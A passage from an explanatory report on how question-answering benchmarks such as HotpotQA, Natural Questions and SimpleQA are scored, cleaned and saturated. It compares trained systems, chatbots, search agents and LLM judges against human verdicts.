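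| Model and method | Where the model finds the answer | Questions | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | not listed | not listed | 84 to 89 |
| Beam Retrieval, trained on HotpotQA | ten paragraphs | 7,405 | 72.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash with IRCoT + HippoRAG2 | paragraphs pooled from 1,000 questions | 1,000 | 67.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash with GRASP | one long text | 200 | 53.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash with ReadAgent | one long text | 200 | 44.5 |
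| GPT-5.4 with ReAct | Wikipedia search | 50 | 36.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with ReAct | Wikipedia search | 50 | 16.7 |

Model quality explains very little of this. GPT-4.1 is older than GPT-5.4. Gemini 3 Flash appears three times, with scores that differ by 23 points, even though Jenkins and colleagues scored all of its answers the same way. The differences were in how the agent searched and what it searched through.

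The samples also differ greatly in size. With 50 questions, the 95 percent confidence interval around GPT-5.4's score of 36 runs from about 23 to 49. Even the top of that range is well below 67.8, so chance does not account for the gap. But chance could explain a difference between 36 and, say, 45.

The lowest scores are partly due to the set-up. In Enabe's experiment, GPT-5.4 with ReAct also got only 86 percent on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Vendrow and colleagues list 96.8 percent on GSM8K for Meta's much older Llama 3 models. GPT-5.4 is surely not worse at school arithmetic. It probably lost points because of the limit of eight rounds, the Wikipedia tools, which don't help with arithmetic, or the way the program extracted its answers. All of these could have lowered its score on HotpotQA too.

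The wording of answers also affects scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored lower in Enabe's test than Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from the same company, which got 26.5 percent. *Omanic* (2026), which introduces a different multi-hop benchmark, offers a possible explanation. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to reason step by step, it did better on multiple-choice questions, but its exact match and F1 scores on open questions fell. It wrote about 1,800 tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer, compared with about 450 for GPT-5.4, and often buried the answer in the text.

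HotpotQA's own leaderboard has a similar entry from June 2024, "Mistral multi hop with very large sources". Its exact match of 8.0 and F1 of 22.1 are both below the 2018 baseline model's scores. The F1 is nearly three times as high as the exact match, as one would expect from a chatbot that often includes the right words in a longer answer.

Trained systems do not have this problem, because they learn from some 90,000 HotpotQA questions what a reference answer looks like, including how long it should be and whether to include a middle name. This helps explain why the best agent with Gemini 3 Flash, a much more capable model in general, scored about the same as an older trained system called AISO. In May 2021, AISO scored 67.5 percent exact match and 80.5 F1 when it searched all of Wikipedia. Five years later, the Gemini agent scored 67.8 and 80.7 on a different sample of questions, with a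 far smaller collection to search.

The highest scores come from Wizwand's *Question Answering on HotpotQA (Exact Match and Token Count)*, a page that collects results from papers. It lists GPT-4.1 at 84, 87 and 89 percent in December 2025, with higher scores for runs that used more tokens. These are control results from an experiment about something else, and the page doesn't give the number of questions or the scoring method. All nine scores listed are whole numbers, which would fit a sample of 100 questions. In that case, the margin of error on the 89 percent score would be about 6 points.

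An exact match of 89 percent under the official rules would be 16 points above the best system trained for the task. It seems more likely that the score comes from an easier selection of questions or a more lenient scorer. The aggregator is useful for finding the paper behind a number, but someone should read that paper before using the number in a comparison.

### Checking the questions by hand

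None of these scores separates the model's mistakes from errors in the benchmark. Vendrow and colleagues at MIT tried to separate them in the project that also produced the cleaned SQuAD questions. They wanted a "platinum benchmark", their term for one with so few faulty questions that a reliable model can answer all of them correctly.

As with SQuAD, they drew 250 questions at random, inspected by hand only those that at least one of several leading models got wrong, and kept the rest. For each inspected question, they could confirm the reference answer, revise it, or remove the question as too ambiguous or badly written to have a definite set of correct answers.

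Many revisions only added acceptable answers. One question asks which Mexican and American film actress Ethel Houbiers dubs into French, and the reference is "Salma Hayek Pinault". The researchers added "Salma Hayek". They counted a question as mislabelled only if the original reference was not among the correct answers. They found 6 mislabelled questions and 66 bad ones. After they removed the bad ones and corrected the rest, 184 questions remained.

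So more than a quarter of the sample was unusable. Yang and colleagues had judged only about 2 percent of their questions unanswerable, but that check would not have caught most of the problems. Vendrow and colleagues usually removed reading questions because they were too open-ended, meaning the text supported more reasonable answers than anyone could list.

The dataset card on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data, gives a fuller breakdown of a slightly later version:

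| What happened to the question | Number |
|---|---|
| All models agreed with the reference, so nobody reviewed it | 48 |
| Reviewers confirmed the reference | 46 |
| Reviewers changed or extended the accepted answers | 89 |
| Reviewers rejected the question | 67 |

On 202 of the 250 questions, at least one model gave an answer that did not match the reference. The reviewers changed the accepted answers to nearly half of the 183 questions they kept. This indicates how much exact match against a single reference can understate accuracy on HotpotQA, even when the question is fine. The cleaning continued after the first release. The paper lists 184 good questions and the card lists 183, and Madry Lab's *platinum-bench*, the project's data repository, records an update to the HotpotQA questions on 26 February 2025.

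Across the 24 models tested, Vendrow and colleagues traced 91 percent of the errors on the original 250 questions to the benchmark itself. They had already used GPT-4o to accept answers that meant the same as the reference, so trivial differences in wording do not account for this. On the 184 good questions the models made an average of 2.3 errors, which implies about 26 on the original sample. A model that made no real mistakes would therefore probably have scored only about 90 percent on the original questions.

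Four models made no errors on the cleaned questions: o1 at high and medium reasoning effort, and both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Zero errors on 184 questions does not prove an error rate of zero. If a model has a true error rate of p, and its errors are independent, the probability that it gets all 184 questions right is (1 − p)^184. To find the highest error rate that is still compatible with a perfect score at the usual 95 percent level, set this probability to 0.05:

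(1 − p)^184 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/184) ≈ 0.016

A model that fails on 1.6 percent of such questions would still get a perfect score one time in twenty, so the result supports an accuracy of at least 98.4 percent on them. That is impressive for reading comprehension, but a company processing a million documents could not rule out 16,000 mistakes.

The four perfect scores don't show that those models are better than the rest, either. All but one of the 24 models made between 0 and 4 errors. If those 23 all had the same true error rate of about 1.1 percent, we would expect about three perfect scores by luck and a similar spread among the rest. Even GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, made only 4 errors, and a difference of 4 to 0 on the same questions is not statistically significant. Only Mistral Small, with 10 errors, did clearly worse. Cleaned HotpotQA is therefore fully saturated, unlike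 cleaned SQuAD, where o1 and o3-mini still had very different scores.

One reason to be careful with the near-perfect scores is that the cleaning depended on the models' answers. The reviewers removed only questions that at least one model had got "wrong", and they saw those answers before deciding. If they sometimes removed a question that was difficult but fair, the remaining set became too easy. They could also have been too generous when they added a model's answer to the list of correct ones.

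This bias is probably too small to change the conclusion. On average, the models matched the reference on well over half of the questions that the reviewers removed. If 10 of the 66 removed questions were fair and a model missed 4 of them, its score on the enlarged set of 194 would be 98 percent instead of 100. The questions that nobody reviewed present the opposite problem, because if all the models agreed with a wrong reference answer, they received credit for a shared mistake. This could affect at most 48 questions, and such agreement should be rare.

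The other, more important reason for caution is that the models had very little to read. Vendrow and colleagues describe HotpotQA as a benchmark that supplies the background knowledge with the question, and the example they print contains just the two relevant paragraphs. The size of the data file suggests that this was the normal format. Each record stores the ten original paragraphs once and the prompt twice, but takes up only about 8.7 kilobytes. That is about right if the prompt contains two paragraphs, and too little if it contains ten of typical length.

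If so, the models were tested on the easiest form of HotpotQA, with no need to search for anything or ignore distractors. In 2018, Yang and colleagues' baseline model scored 5 F1 points higher on the development questions when they removed the eight distractors. The perfect scores show that models can reliably combine facts from two short texts they are given, but not that they can find those texts. Benchmarks such as BrowseComp now test that search with much harder questions.

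## Natural Questions: why the recorded score stayed far below 100 percent

The best chatbots can fairly be called near-perfect on the cleaned HotpotQA questions, but the published scores for Natural Questions, which Google released in 2019, are much lower. Systems that search Wikipedia for the answer have mostly had exact-match scores between about 40 and 60 percent, and one language model answering from memory got only 15. These scores don't support a claim of near-perfect accuracy, but they also don't accurately measure how often the systems are right. When people read the answers in 2023, they accepted up to 80 percent of them.

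### Questions from people who did not know the answer

The people who wrote the SQuAD and HotpotQA questions had the answers in front of them. *Natural Questions* (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, 2019) instead used queries that people had typed into Google. The researchers took queries of at least eight words that several users had issued within a short time, and used simple grammatical patterns to pick out likely questions. One pattern matches queries that start with "who" followed directly by a verb, such as "who owned most of the railroads in the 1800s". The researchers then ran each query through Google and kept it only if a Wikipedia page was among the top five results.

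About 50 annotators labeled these pairs of query and page, spending an average of 80 seconds on each pair. An annotator first decided, from the query alone, whether it was a good question. Annotators were supposed to reject ambiguous queries and requests for opinions. For a good question, the annotator looked for a long answer, meaning the first paragraph, table or list on the page that contained everything needed to answer it. The annotator then marked a short answer within the long answer if there was one, usually a name, a date or a few other words.

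Annotators rejected 14 percent of the queries and found no answer on the page for another 37 percent. They marked a long answer for the remaining 49 percent, and a short answer (or "yes" or "no") for 36 percent of all queries. A system therefore has to decide whether the page answers the question. SQuAD 2.0 also tests this, but Kwiatkowski and colleagues argued that a program needs little reasoning to recognise questions written to be unanswerable.

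The 307,373 training questions have one annotation each, while the 7,830 development questions and 7,842 test questions have five each. If at least two of the five annotators found an answer, the system has to match one of their answers, and otherwise it has to abstain.

People do not score especially well under these rules. The F1 scores below are calculated over questions rather than shared words. Precision is the share of the system's answers that count as correct, and recall is the share of answerable questions that it gets right. On short answers, a single annotator scored 57.5 against five others. To estimate the highest score a model could reach, the researchers pooled the annotations of 20 people and used the most common answer, or no answer if fewer than eight people had found one. This "super-annotator" scored 75.7. The better of their two trained systems scored 35.1 on the test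 set.

On the original task, even the pooled judgment of 20 people scored far below 100. This method is stricter than HotpotQA's human baseline, which used the most favourable comparison for each item. Kwiatkowski and colleagues criticised that baseline because it may set a target that no system can reach.

### The open-domain version and its scores

Most quoted scores come from an open-domain version of Natural Questions. *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* (Lee, Chang and Toutanova, 2019) introduced it, along with open-domain versions of four other existing datasets. The system no longer gets the Wikipedia page, and it learns only from pairs of questions and short answers. The test set, usually called NQ-open, has 3,610 questions from the original benchmark's development set.

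Real queries made it harder to find the right passage. On Natural Questions and two other datasets whose question writers did not know the answers, a trained retriever beat BM25, a standard word-matching method, by 6 to 19 points of exact match. This is probably because people who have just read a paragraph tend to reuse its words in their questions, while these writers had to guess them.

The table gives exact-match scores on all 3,610 questions, as compiled in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023). The retrieval systems are the "base" sizes, and larger versions can score higher.

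| System | Year | Where the answer comes from | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | 2020 | Wikipedia search | 40.9 |
| FiD | 2021 | Wikipedia search | 46.5 |
| EMDR² | 2021 | Wikipedia search | 51.5 |
| R2-D2 | 2021 | Wikipedia search | 52.4 |
| InstructGPT, no examples | 2023 | memory | 14.6 |
| InstructGPT, 64 examples | 2023 | memory | 29.9 |

DPR copies its answer from a retrieved passage. FiD reads up to 100 passages together and writes its own answer. InstructGPT is an OpenAI language model from shortly before ChatGPT, and the year given for it is when it was tested. The 64 examples are training-set questions and answers that the researchers put before each test question.

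Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, tested a larger version of FiD that used passages found by DPR, and it scored 59.2. They had first removed about a sixth of the questions as outdated or faulty, so part of the increase may come from the remaining questions being easier.

A general-purpose language model is not much worse at answering questions than a small system built for the purpose, although the scores in the table make it look that way.

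### How a correct answer scores zero

One question in the benchmark asks what Beijing was previously known as, and the reference answer is "Peking". A system that answered "Jicheng", an older name for the city, would score 0 on exact match, because normalising the text only removes the capital letters and the two answers still differ. It would also score 0 on token F1, because the answers share no words.

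Like the sentence about Malfunkshun, the full sentence "Beijing was previously known as Peking" gets an exact-match score of 0. A looser rule that accepts any answer containing the reference answer would count it as correct. That rule would still reject "Jicheng". Accepting "Jicheng" would require either a longer list of reference answers or a judge who knows that Beijing has had several names.

Sometimes the score depends on which annotators saw the question. Kwiatkowski and colleagues asked 25 people where blood is pumped after it leaves the right ventricle. Six marked "to the lungs", four "the lungs" and four "lungs". Another six chose longer, more precise phrases, for instance about the pulmonary arteries, and five decided the page had no adequate short answer.

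Exact match ignores "the", so eight of the 25 people in effect answered "lungs". "To the lungs" does not match it because of the extra "to". If five of the 25 people, drawn at random, had supplied the references, the probability that none of those eight was among them would be

C(17, 5) / C(25, 5) = 6,188 / 53,130 ≈ 0.12

A system that answered "lungs" would therefore score zero about 12 percent of the time through bad luck alone.

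### What people accepted

To find out how often correct answers get no credit, Kamalloo and colleagues drew 301 of the 3,610 questions at random and collected answers from twelve systems, which gave them 1,490 distinct question-answer pairs. Two of the researchers judged every pair and could use a search engine. They did not know which system an answer came from, or whether it was a reference answer. A third person settled their 202 disagreements.

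Scores rose by an average of 24 points. The table includes six of the twelve systems. Its last column, calculated from the other two, shows the percentage of each system's accepted answers that exactly matched a reference.

| System | Exact match | Accepted by people | Accepted answers that matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, no examples | 12.6 | 71.4 | 18 |
| InstructGPT, 64 examples | 33.9 | 75.8 | 45 |
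| DPR | 45.9 | 58.8 | 78 |
| FiD | 47.8 | 64.8 | 74 |
| R2-D2 | 52.8 | 71.4 | 74 |
| EMDR² | 53.2 | 73.1 | 73 |

The last column roughly shows the ceiling under exact match. If R2-D2 answered every question correctly but kept phrasing its answers as it does now, it would score about 74 percent. InstructGPT without examples would score about 18 percent. These estimates assume that correct answers to the harder questions would match as often as correct answers to the easier ones, which may not be true. Still, the ceiling on this benchmark varies with how closely a system has learned to imitate the annotators.

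The 64 examples raised InstructGPT's exact match by 21 points but the share of answers that people accepted by only 4 percentage points, which could be chance on 301 questions. Most of the gain in exact match came from a change in the format of the answers rather than an improvement in knowledge.

Human judgment also changed the ranking. InstructGPT with examples came eleventh out of twelve by exact match, 12 points behind DPR, but first when people judged the answers, 17 points ahead of DPR. It may not have been the best system, since its lead over the next best systems was only 2.7 points, less than one standard error, but it was certainly better than DPR.

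Wang and colleagues carried out a larger check in April 2023, published as a dataset called EVOUNA. They judged five systems' answers to 3,020 questions. For the four chatbots and language models, they replaced exact match with a more lenient rule that a reference answer must appear somewhere in the system's answer.

| System | Automatic matching | Accepted by people |
|---|---|---|
| DPR + FiD | 59.2 | 68.9 |
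| GPT-3.5 | 50.7 | 65.5 |
| ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 | 57.9 | 73.0 |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4 | 61.8 | 78.8 |
| Bing Chat, with web search | 65.4 | 79.9 |

The GPT-3.5 in this table is the model Kamalloo and colleagues call InstructGPT. Without examples in the prompt, its exact-match score was 14.6 percent, while about 51 percent of its answers contained a reference answer. The two figures come from slightly different sets of questions, but most of the difference must come from the scoring rule.

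The two groups of people did not agree about this model either. One accepted 71.4 percent of its answers and the other 65.5 percent, but they used different samples and different standards. Kamalloo and colleagues asked whether an answer was true, while Wang and colleagues judged it against the references and kept some references that contained factual errors. One of Wang and colleagues' questions asks where the greasers live in *The Outsiders*, a novel about teenage gangs, and the reference answer is "Tulsa, Oklahoma". GPT-3.5 answered that they live in a poor part of town called the East Side, which is true of the novel, but the judges marked it wrong. Kamalloo and colleagues might well have accepted it, since they allowed both a stadium and its city as answers to a question about where a football game is held.

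Human judges rated GPT-4 and Bing Chat around 80 percent accurate, which is still well short of near-perfect. But that result is more than three years old, and both systems are weak by the standards of late 2026, so 80 percent is best read as a lower limit on what current models can do.

### Different names, missing answers and old dates

Kamalloo and colleagues found 493 cases in which people accepted an answer that exact match had rejected, and sorted them by cause. In 50.3 percent of them, the answer meant the same as a reference answer but used different words. Typical examples are "B. R. Ambedkar" for "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar" and "citizens" for "ordinary citizens". The questions and reference answers in these cases are sound, so a better scoring rule would solve the problem.

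Another 20.6 percent came mostly from questions with more correct answers than the references listed. One asks for an example of a government monopoly in the United States, and the references leave out the United States Postal Service. In 15.0 percent, the answer was more or less specific than the reference. "1960" and "July 4, 1960" are both reasonable answers when the question is when the fiftieth star was added to the American flag, but they do not match.

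Ambiguous questions and wrong reference answers accounted for the remaining 14 percent or so. These percentages are shares of mismatched answers, so a question that several systems answered correctly in different ways counts several times. Readers therefore cannot use them to work out how many of the benchmark's questions are faulty.

Some questions are ambiguous in the open-domain version, NQ-open, even though the annotators were told to reject ambiguous queries. They answered each question from a particular Wikipedia page, which often made clear what the question was about, but NQ-open omits the page. Without it, a question about the corporate tax rate in Great Britain has a different answer for each period, and the system has no way to determine which period the annotator had in mind. Kamalloo and colleagues note that Min and colleagues, who built the AmbigQA benchmark of ambiguous questions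 in 2020, had already found ambiguity to be prevalent in NQ-open.

Wrong labels lower the highest achievable score by a fixed amount, but outdated answers lower it a little more each year. One question asks when the next episode of the television series *iZombie* airs, and the judges accepted both 26 February 2018 and 7 May 2018 because each was correct on some day. The reference answers don't change, so a system that searches an old copy of Wikipedia can still match them, while a search agent that reads today's web will find today's answer and get no credit for it.

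Wang and colleagues tried to remove such items before judging any answers. They dropped 590 of the 3,610 questions, or 16 percent, because the answers change with time or the references were clearly wrong or badly formatted. They do not report how many fell into each group. If no answer to any of the 590 could match its reference, even a system with perfect phrasing could score only about 84 percent on the full test set. The true effect is probably smaller, because some systems give the outdated answer, which matches the reference.

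Some reference answers were wrong from the start. The reference answer for the largest ethnic group in Mexico is "K'iche", a Maya people who live mainly in Guatemala, but it should be "Mestizos". To measure how common such errors were, four experts who had written the annotation guidelines checked a sample for Kwiatkowski and colleagues. They judged 51 percent of the short answers clearly correct, 33 percent correct but debatable, and 16 percent wrong. Some of their doubts concerned small details. For a question about the first person to see Earth from space, the experts hesitated over Yuri Gagarin partly because they were unsure whether his spacecraft had a window.

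The experts checked single annotations, but each question in the development set has five, so their finding does not mean that 16 percent of the test questions are impossible to answer correctly. If one annotator was wrong and another was right, a correct answer still matches, but a system that repeats the wrong annotator's mistake also gets credit.

Results on an older set of questions, CuratedTREC, suggest that careful preparation brings scores closer to 100 percent. The set has 444 questions from a 2002 competition. Its editors removed ambiguous and outdated questions by hand, and its reference answers are patterns that allow for several spellings and phrasings. When Kamalloo and colleagues repeated their experiment on it, automatic scoring understated accuracy by an average of 9.9 points, compared with 24 on Natural Questions. People accepted 92 percent of the answers that InstructGPT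 gave from memory after seeing examples, compared with 75.8 percent on Natural Questions. CuratedTREC's questions may also have been easier, so the cleaning may not explain the whole difference.

### Answers that systems may have seen before

The faults described so far mostly make scores too low, but overlap between training and test questions could make them too high. Kwiatkowski and colleagues split their questions at random. No two questions are worded identically, but 79 percent of the Wikipedia pages in the development set also appear in the training set. A system can therefore learn what people tend to ask about a page before it is tested on that page.

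To measure how far copying alone would go, the researchers included a baseline that found the training question with the most similar wording and reused its long answer. It scored 32.4 F1 on the development set, compared with 54.8 for their best trained system. Another baseline, which chose the first paragraph of every page, scored 27.8, so using the training questions added less than 5 points. This applies only to long answers on a given page. A system that answers from memory has more to gain from copying, because a reworded training question may give it the exact short answer it needs.

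Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, tried to remove ambiguity and contamination before testing search agents on seven benchmarks, including Natural Questions and HotpotQA. All the agents were built on Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, and most had further training in how to search. The average F1 across the seven benchmarks was 33.5 for the model without this training and 39.8 for the best agent, ASearcher.

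These scores are lower than those from 2021 partly because of how the researchers cleaned the data. They removed a question as ambiguous if an agent got full credit for a guess while a stronger model, GPT-4.1-mini, declined to answer and gave a good reason. For example, the agent got full credit for answering "John von Neumann" to "Who developed the CPU?", although no single person developed it. They also removed a question as contaminated if the agents could answer it without searching.

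Both rules remove questions that agents got right, which lowers scores. They keep questions on which a correct answer failed to match a bad reference, which was the main problem in the human studies. The contamination rule is also very broad, because a model may know who wrote a famous novel from reading about the novel, without having seen the benchmark. Removing such questions suits the purpose of testing how agents search, but the resulting scores cannot be compared with earlier NQ-open scores.

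The study does show that the trained agents often answered too early, a weakness that answer scores don't measure. In 35 percent of their runs, they gave a final answer without ever having found good evidence, although the untrained model did so in 63 percent. When the trained agents had found clear and sufficient evidence, 31.6 percent of their answers were correct, compared with 8.4 percent when they answered without supporting evidence.

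### Can a language model do the judging?

Having people check 3,610 answers for every new model is too slow and expensive. The obvious substitute is an LLM judge, and both 2023 studies tested one against their human verdicts.

Kamalloo and colleagues found that using a language model as the judge recovered most of the correct answers that exact match had rejected. Of 493 such answers, InstructGPT still rejected 149 and GPT-4 rejected 137. The judges handled different names and levels of detail well. They did worse on questions with long lists of possible answers, and were hardly better than exact match when the question was ambiguous or the reference answer was wrong. For example, a judge given "K'iche" as the reference answer will mark "Mestizos" wrong unless it overrules the reference.

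The same judges also accepted answers that people had rejected. When given no examples, InstructGPT tends to add background information to its answers, some of it made up. People rejected 86 of its answers, 47 of which contained claims that no source supported. As judges, InstructGPT accepted 30 of those 47 and GPT-4 accepted 9. One rejected answer names Jack Nicholson as the winner of the 1975 Oscar for best actor. He received it in 1976 for a film released in 1975, so the human verdict is debatable.

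These errors distort comparisons between models. The InstructGPT judge scored InstructGPT at 77.1 percent without examples and 67.8 percent with them, while people scored the two versions at 71.4 and 75.8 percent. The judge overrated long answers and underrated short ones, so it ranked the two versions in the wrong order, by a margin of 9 points.

Wang and colleagues used the same model as a judge and found nearly the opposite problem. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each method agreed with their human verdicts.

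| Answers from | Automatic matching | GPT-3.5 as judge | A second person |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPR + FiD | 89.7 | 93.6 | 96.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 84.8 | 84.1 | 96.8 |
| ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 | 80.3 | 82.2 | 95.6 |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4 | 82.5 | 80.9 | 96.6 |
| Bing Chat | 82.3 | 69.5 | 95.5 |

The judge was good at assessing the short answers of DPR and FiD, but on long answers it was no better than checking whether the reference answer appeared in the text. It rejected so many of Bing Chat's correct answers that Bing Chat scored 54.1 percent, the lowest of the five systems, although people had given it the highest score. The judge also accepted some plainly wrong answers, such as Bidhan Chandra Roy for the first chief minister of West Bengal, where the reference answer is Prafulla Chandra Ghosh.

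The same judge, marking the same model's answers to questions from the same benchmark, overrated them by about 6 points in one study and underrated them by about 7 in the other. The instructions probably explain part of the difference. Kamalloo and colleagues gave the judge the reference and asked whether the candidate answer was correct, so it could use its own knowledge, while Wang and colleagues told it to decide according to the references. Differences in the human evaluators' standards may explain some of the rest.

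The wording of the instruction matters. When Wang and colleagues asked the judge to reason step by step, its agreement with people on Bing Chat's answers rose from 69.5 to 80.4 percent. When they asked it to give reasons for its verdict, agreement fell to 55.6 percent. Step-by-step reasoning also slightly lowered agreement on FiD's short answers, so no single instruction was best for every system.

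GPT-3.5 is a poor judge by current standards. More recent judges, like the best of those described earlier, are much better at recognising that two short answers mean the same thing, but that does not help when the reference answer is out of date or the question has several meanings. People have trouble with these cases too. Kamalloo and colleagues had two annotators judge answers by whether they were true, and the two disagreed on 13.6 percent of them, mostly on ambiguous, list-style or time-dependent questions. Wang and colleagues judged answers by the references after removing many of the bad questions, and a second person disagreed only about 4 percent of the time. A judge can therefore reach high agreement by following the references closely, including the wrong ones.

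### A stagnated score

Exact-match scores on Natural Questions had stagnated by 2021 or 2022. The two best systems in the comparison, R2-D2 and EMDR², were 0.9 points apart on 3,610 questions, which is less than one standard error. The benchmark was not saturated, because both systems scored about 20 points below the roughly 74 percent that their way of phrasing answers would allow.

Much of the shortfall came from the way answers were scored. Across the twelve systems, the rank correlation between exact match and human verdicts, known as Kendall's tau, was only 0.23, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The two methods therefore ranked a pair of systems the same way only about 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. More capable models could not have fixed this, because exact match penalised the most capable models most.

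The human verdicts do not show saturation either. In April 2023, GPT-4 and Bing Chat were too close to rank, but both were at least about 6 points ahead of the older ChatGPT model, and a fifth of their answers were still wrong when judged against the reference answers. Akhtar and colleagues include Natural Questions among their 60 benchmarks, but their index is based on recorded scores, so it cannot correct for a scoring rule that ranks the models in the wrong order.

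A current model might well be near-perfect on the questions that have a clear, lasting answer. To find out, someone would have to do for Natural Questions what Vendrow and colleagues did for HotpotQA, and also attach a date to every question whose answer can change.

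## SimpleQA: answering from memory and answering with search

Many Natural Questions items have several correct answers, or an answer that changes over time. OpenAI tried to avoid both problems with SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that it released on 30 October 2024. About a year later, models that could search the web answered almost all of them correctly. Models that answered from memory were far behind, and their best score on one public list was 74 percent in February 2026.

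### How OpenAI built and graded the questions

Wei, Nguyen and colleagues set out the rules for SimpleQA's questions in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024). OpenAI hired people to browse the web and write questions, each with a link to a page that supports the answer. Each question had to have one indisputable answer that would not change over time. For example, writers could not ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because both "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would be correct. They had to ask "which city" or "which company". One typical question is who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (answer: Michio Sugeno).

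The questions also had to be hard. Each question's writer looked at answers from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep the question only if at least one answer was wrong. This could have produced questions that were hard for OpenAI's models but easy for other companies' models, so Wei and colleagues also tested models from Anthropic. The best of those did worse than GPT-4o, although it declined to answer a third of the questions.

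A second person then answered each question without seeing the first answer. OpenAI kept the question only if the two answers agreed and their sources came from at least two websites. A third person then answered 1,000 of the questions and matched the reference answer 94.4 percent of the time. Wei and colleagues attributed half of the 56 mismatches to errors by the grader or the third person, and the other half to flaws in the questions. One question had two correct answers because John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was at the Pacific National Exhibition in both 2014 and 2015. They therefore estimated that about 3 percent of the items are faulty, which puts the ceiling on scores at roughly 97 percent. The third person's check would miss any mistake that all three people shared.

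An LLM judge grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina in the 2022 World Cup, and the reference answer is Wout Weghorst. "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" counts as incorrect, and "I don't know" as not attempted. When Wei and colleagues read 300 graded answers themselves, they disagreed with the judge on two. SQuAD 2.0 also lets models abstain, but as the correct response to unanswerable questions. Every SimpleQA question is supposed to have an answer, so abstaining signals a gap in the model's knowledge.

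The first results, all without search, were low:

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7 | 48.1 | 9.2 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 60.8 | 1.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 36.1 | 35.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.6 | 90.5 | 0.9 |

OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) presents the benchmark as a replacement for saturated older ones, including Natural Questions. It is doubtful that Natural Questions was saturated, since human judges had marked a fifth of GPT-4's answers wrong in April 2023, but SimpleQA was clearly harder.

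### Two score histories

The Chinese developer DeepSeek reports SimpleQA scores among its tests of tool use. Its model V3.1-Terminus scored 96.8 percent, and V3.2-Exp, from autumn 2025, scored 97.1. Both scores are at the estimated ceiling, which is approximate because 28 faulty questions in a sample of 1,000 could mean that anywhere from about 2 to 4 percent of the full set is faulty.

A stronger model could gain only a point or so, which is better evidence of saturation than the small gap between the two scores. The gap is less than one standard error, but DeepSeek deliberately trained the two models in similar ways. Both models also scored higher than the third person in OpenAI's quality check, whose 94.4 percent is the closest SimpleQA has to a human baseline with web access. The models may have found some answers in online copies of the benchmark, a problem that has received more attention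 on BrowseComp. V3.2-Exp scored only 40.1 percent on BrowseComp, whose answers are deliberately hard to find.

Scores without search have risen much more slowly. Wizwand's *Fact-seeking Question Answering on SimpleQA no web*, a list from December 2025, has GPT-5-thinking at 55 percent and the older o3 at 54. Wizwand's *Knowledge Retrieval on SimpleQA*, from February 2026, has higher scores:

| Model | Accuracy |
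|---|---|
| ERNIE 5.0 | 74.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.0 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 51.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2-Thinking | 28.0 |

The February list does not specify whether the models could use tools, but they almost certainly had no search, since Google researchers measured Gemini 2.5 Pro at 55.1 without tools, close to its score in the list. If the models had no search, DeepSeek V3.2-Thinking got 28 percent from memory, while the closely related V3.2-Exp got 97 percent with search.

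### Remembering a fact and finding it

A language model learns facts by predicting the next word in a very large amount of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains why this works badly for rare facts. Large models seldom misspell words because spelling follows patterns that occur in millions of documents. But a person's birthday follows no pattern, so if it appears in only a few documents, the model has little to learn from, and a guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

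With search, a model can answer without having learned the fact, but it has to write a query, choose a page and read the answer from it. SimpleQA makes the first two steps fairly easy. Its questions usually name the person, album or award they are about, unlike HotpotQA's bridge questions, and OpenAI's rules guarantee that at least one supporting page existed when the writer looked. Once the model has the right page, it needs only the reading comprehension that SQuAD tested.

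Storing facts may no longer be the main obstacle to answering from memory. In *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, Calderon and Yona (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia in two ways. They tested storage by giving a model a context like the one in which the fact would have appeared during training and having it supply the missing part. They tested recall by asking about the fact directly, with different wordings and in both directions.

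Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but failed to recall 26 to 34 percent of them when they answered immediately and 11 to 12 percent when they could reason first. Rare facts were stored almost as often as popular ones but were much harder to recall. A model might therefore complete a sentence about Michio Sugeno with the name of the award, but fail to answer when asked who won it in 2010.

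These percentages probably don't carry over to SimpleQA, whose writers chose questions that models got wrong. The context in the storage test may also have helped models guess some facts they had not stored. Still, the results explain how a model can improve at closed-book questions by getting better at recalling facts it has already stored.

Google now tests memory and search with different questions. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) includes trivia questions for models without tools and harder questions for models that all use the same search tool. One of the search questions asks for the sum of the birth years of three Olympic boxers, whom the model must first identify. Gemini 3 Pro's error rate was 35 percent lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's on the memory questions and 55 percent lower on the search questions.

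SimpleQA's lifespan therefore depends on whether models can search. Models with search saturated it in about a year, but it was still unsaturated after fifteen months for models without search. The best model in Wizwand's list was then more than 20 points below the estimated ceiling and nearly 5 points ahead of the next.

### SimpleQA Verified

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) reduced the benchmark to 1,000 questions in *SimpleQA Verified*, which is intended only for models without tools. They found that models with tools score nearly perfectly on this version too.

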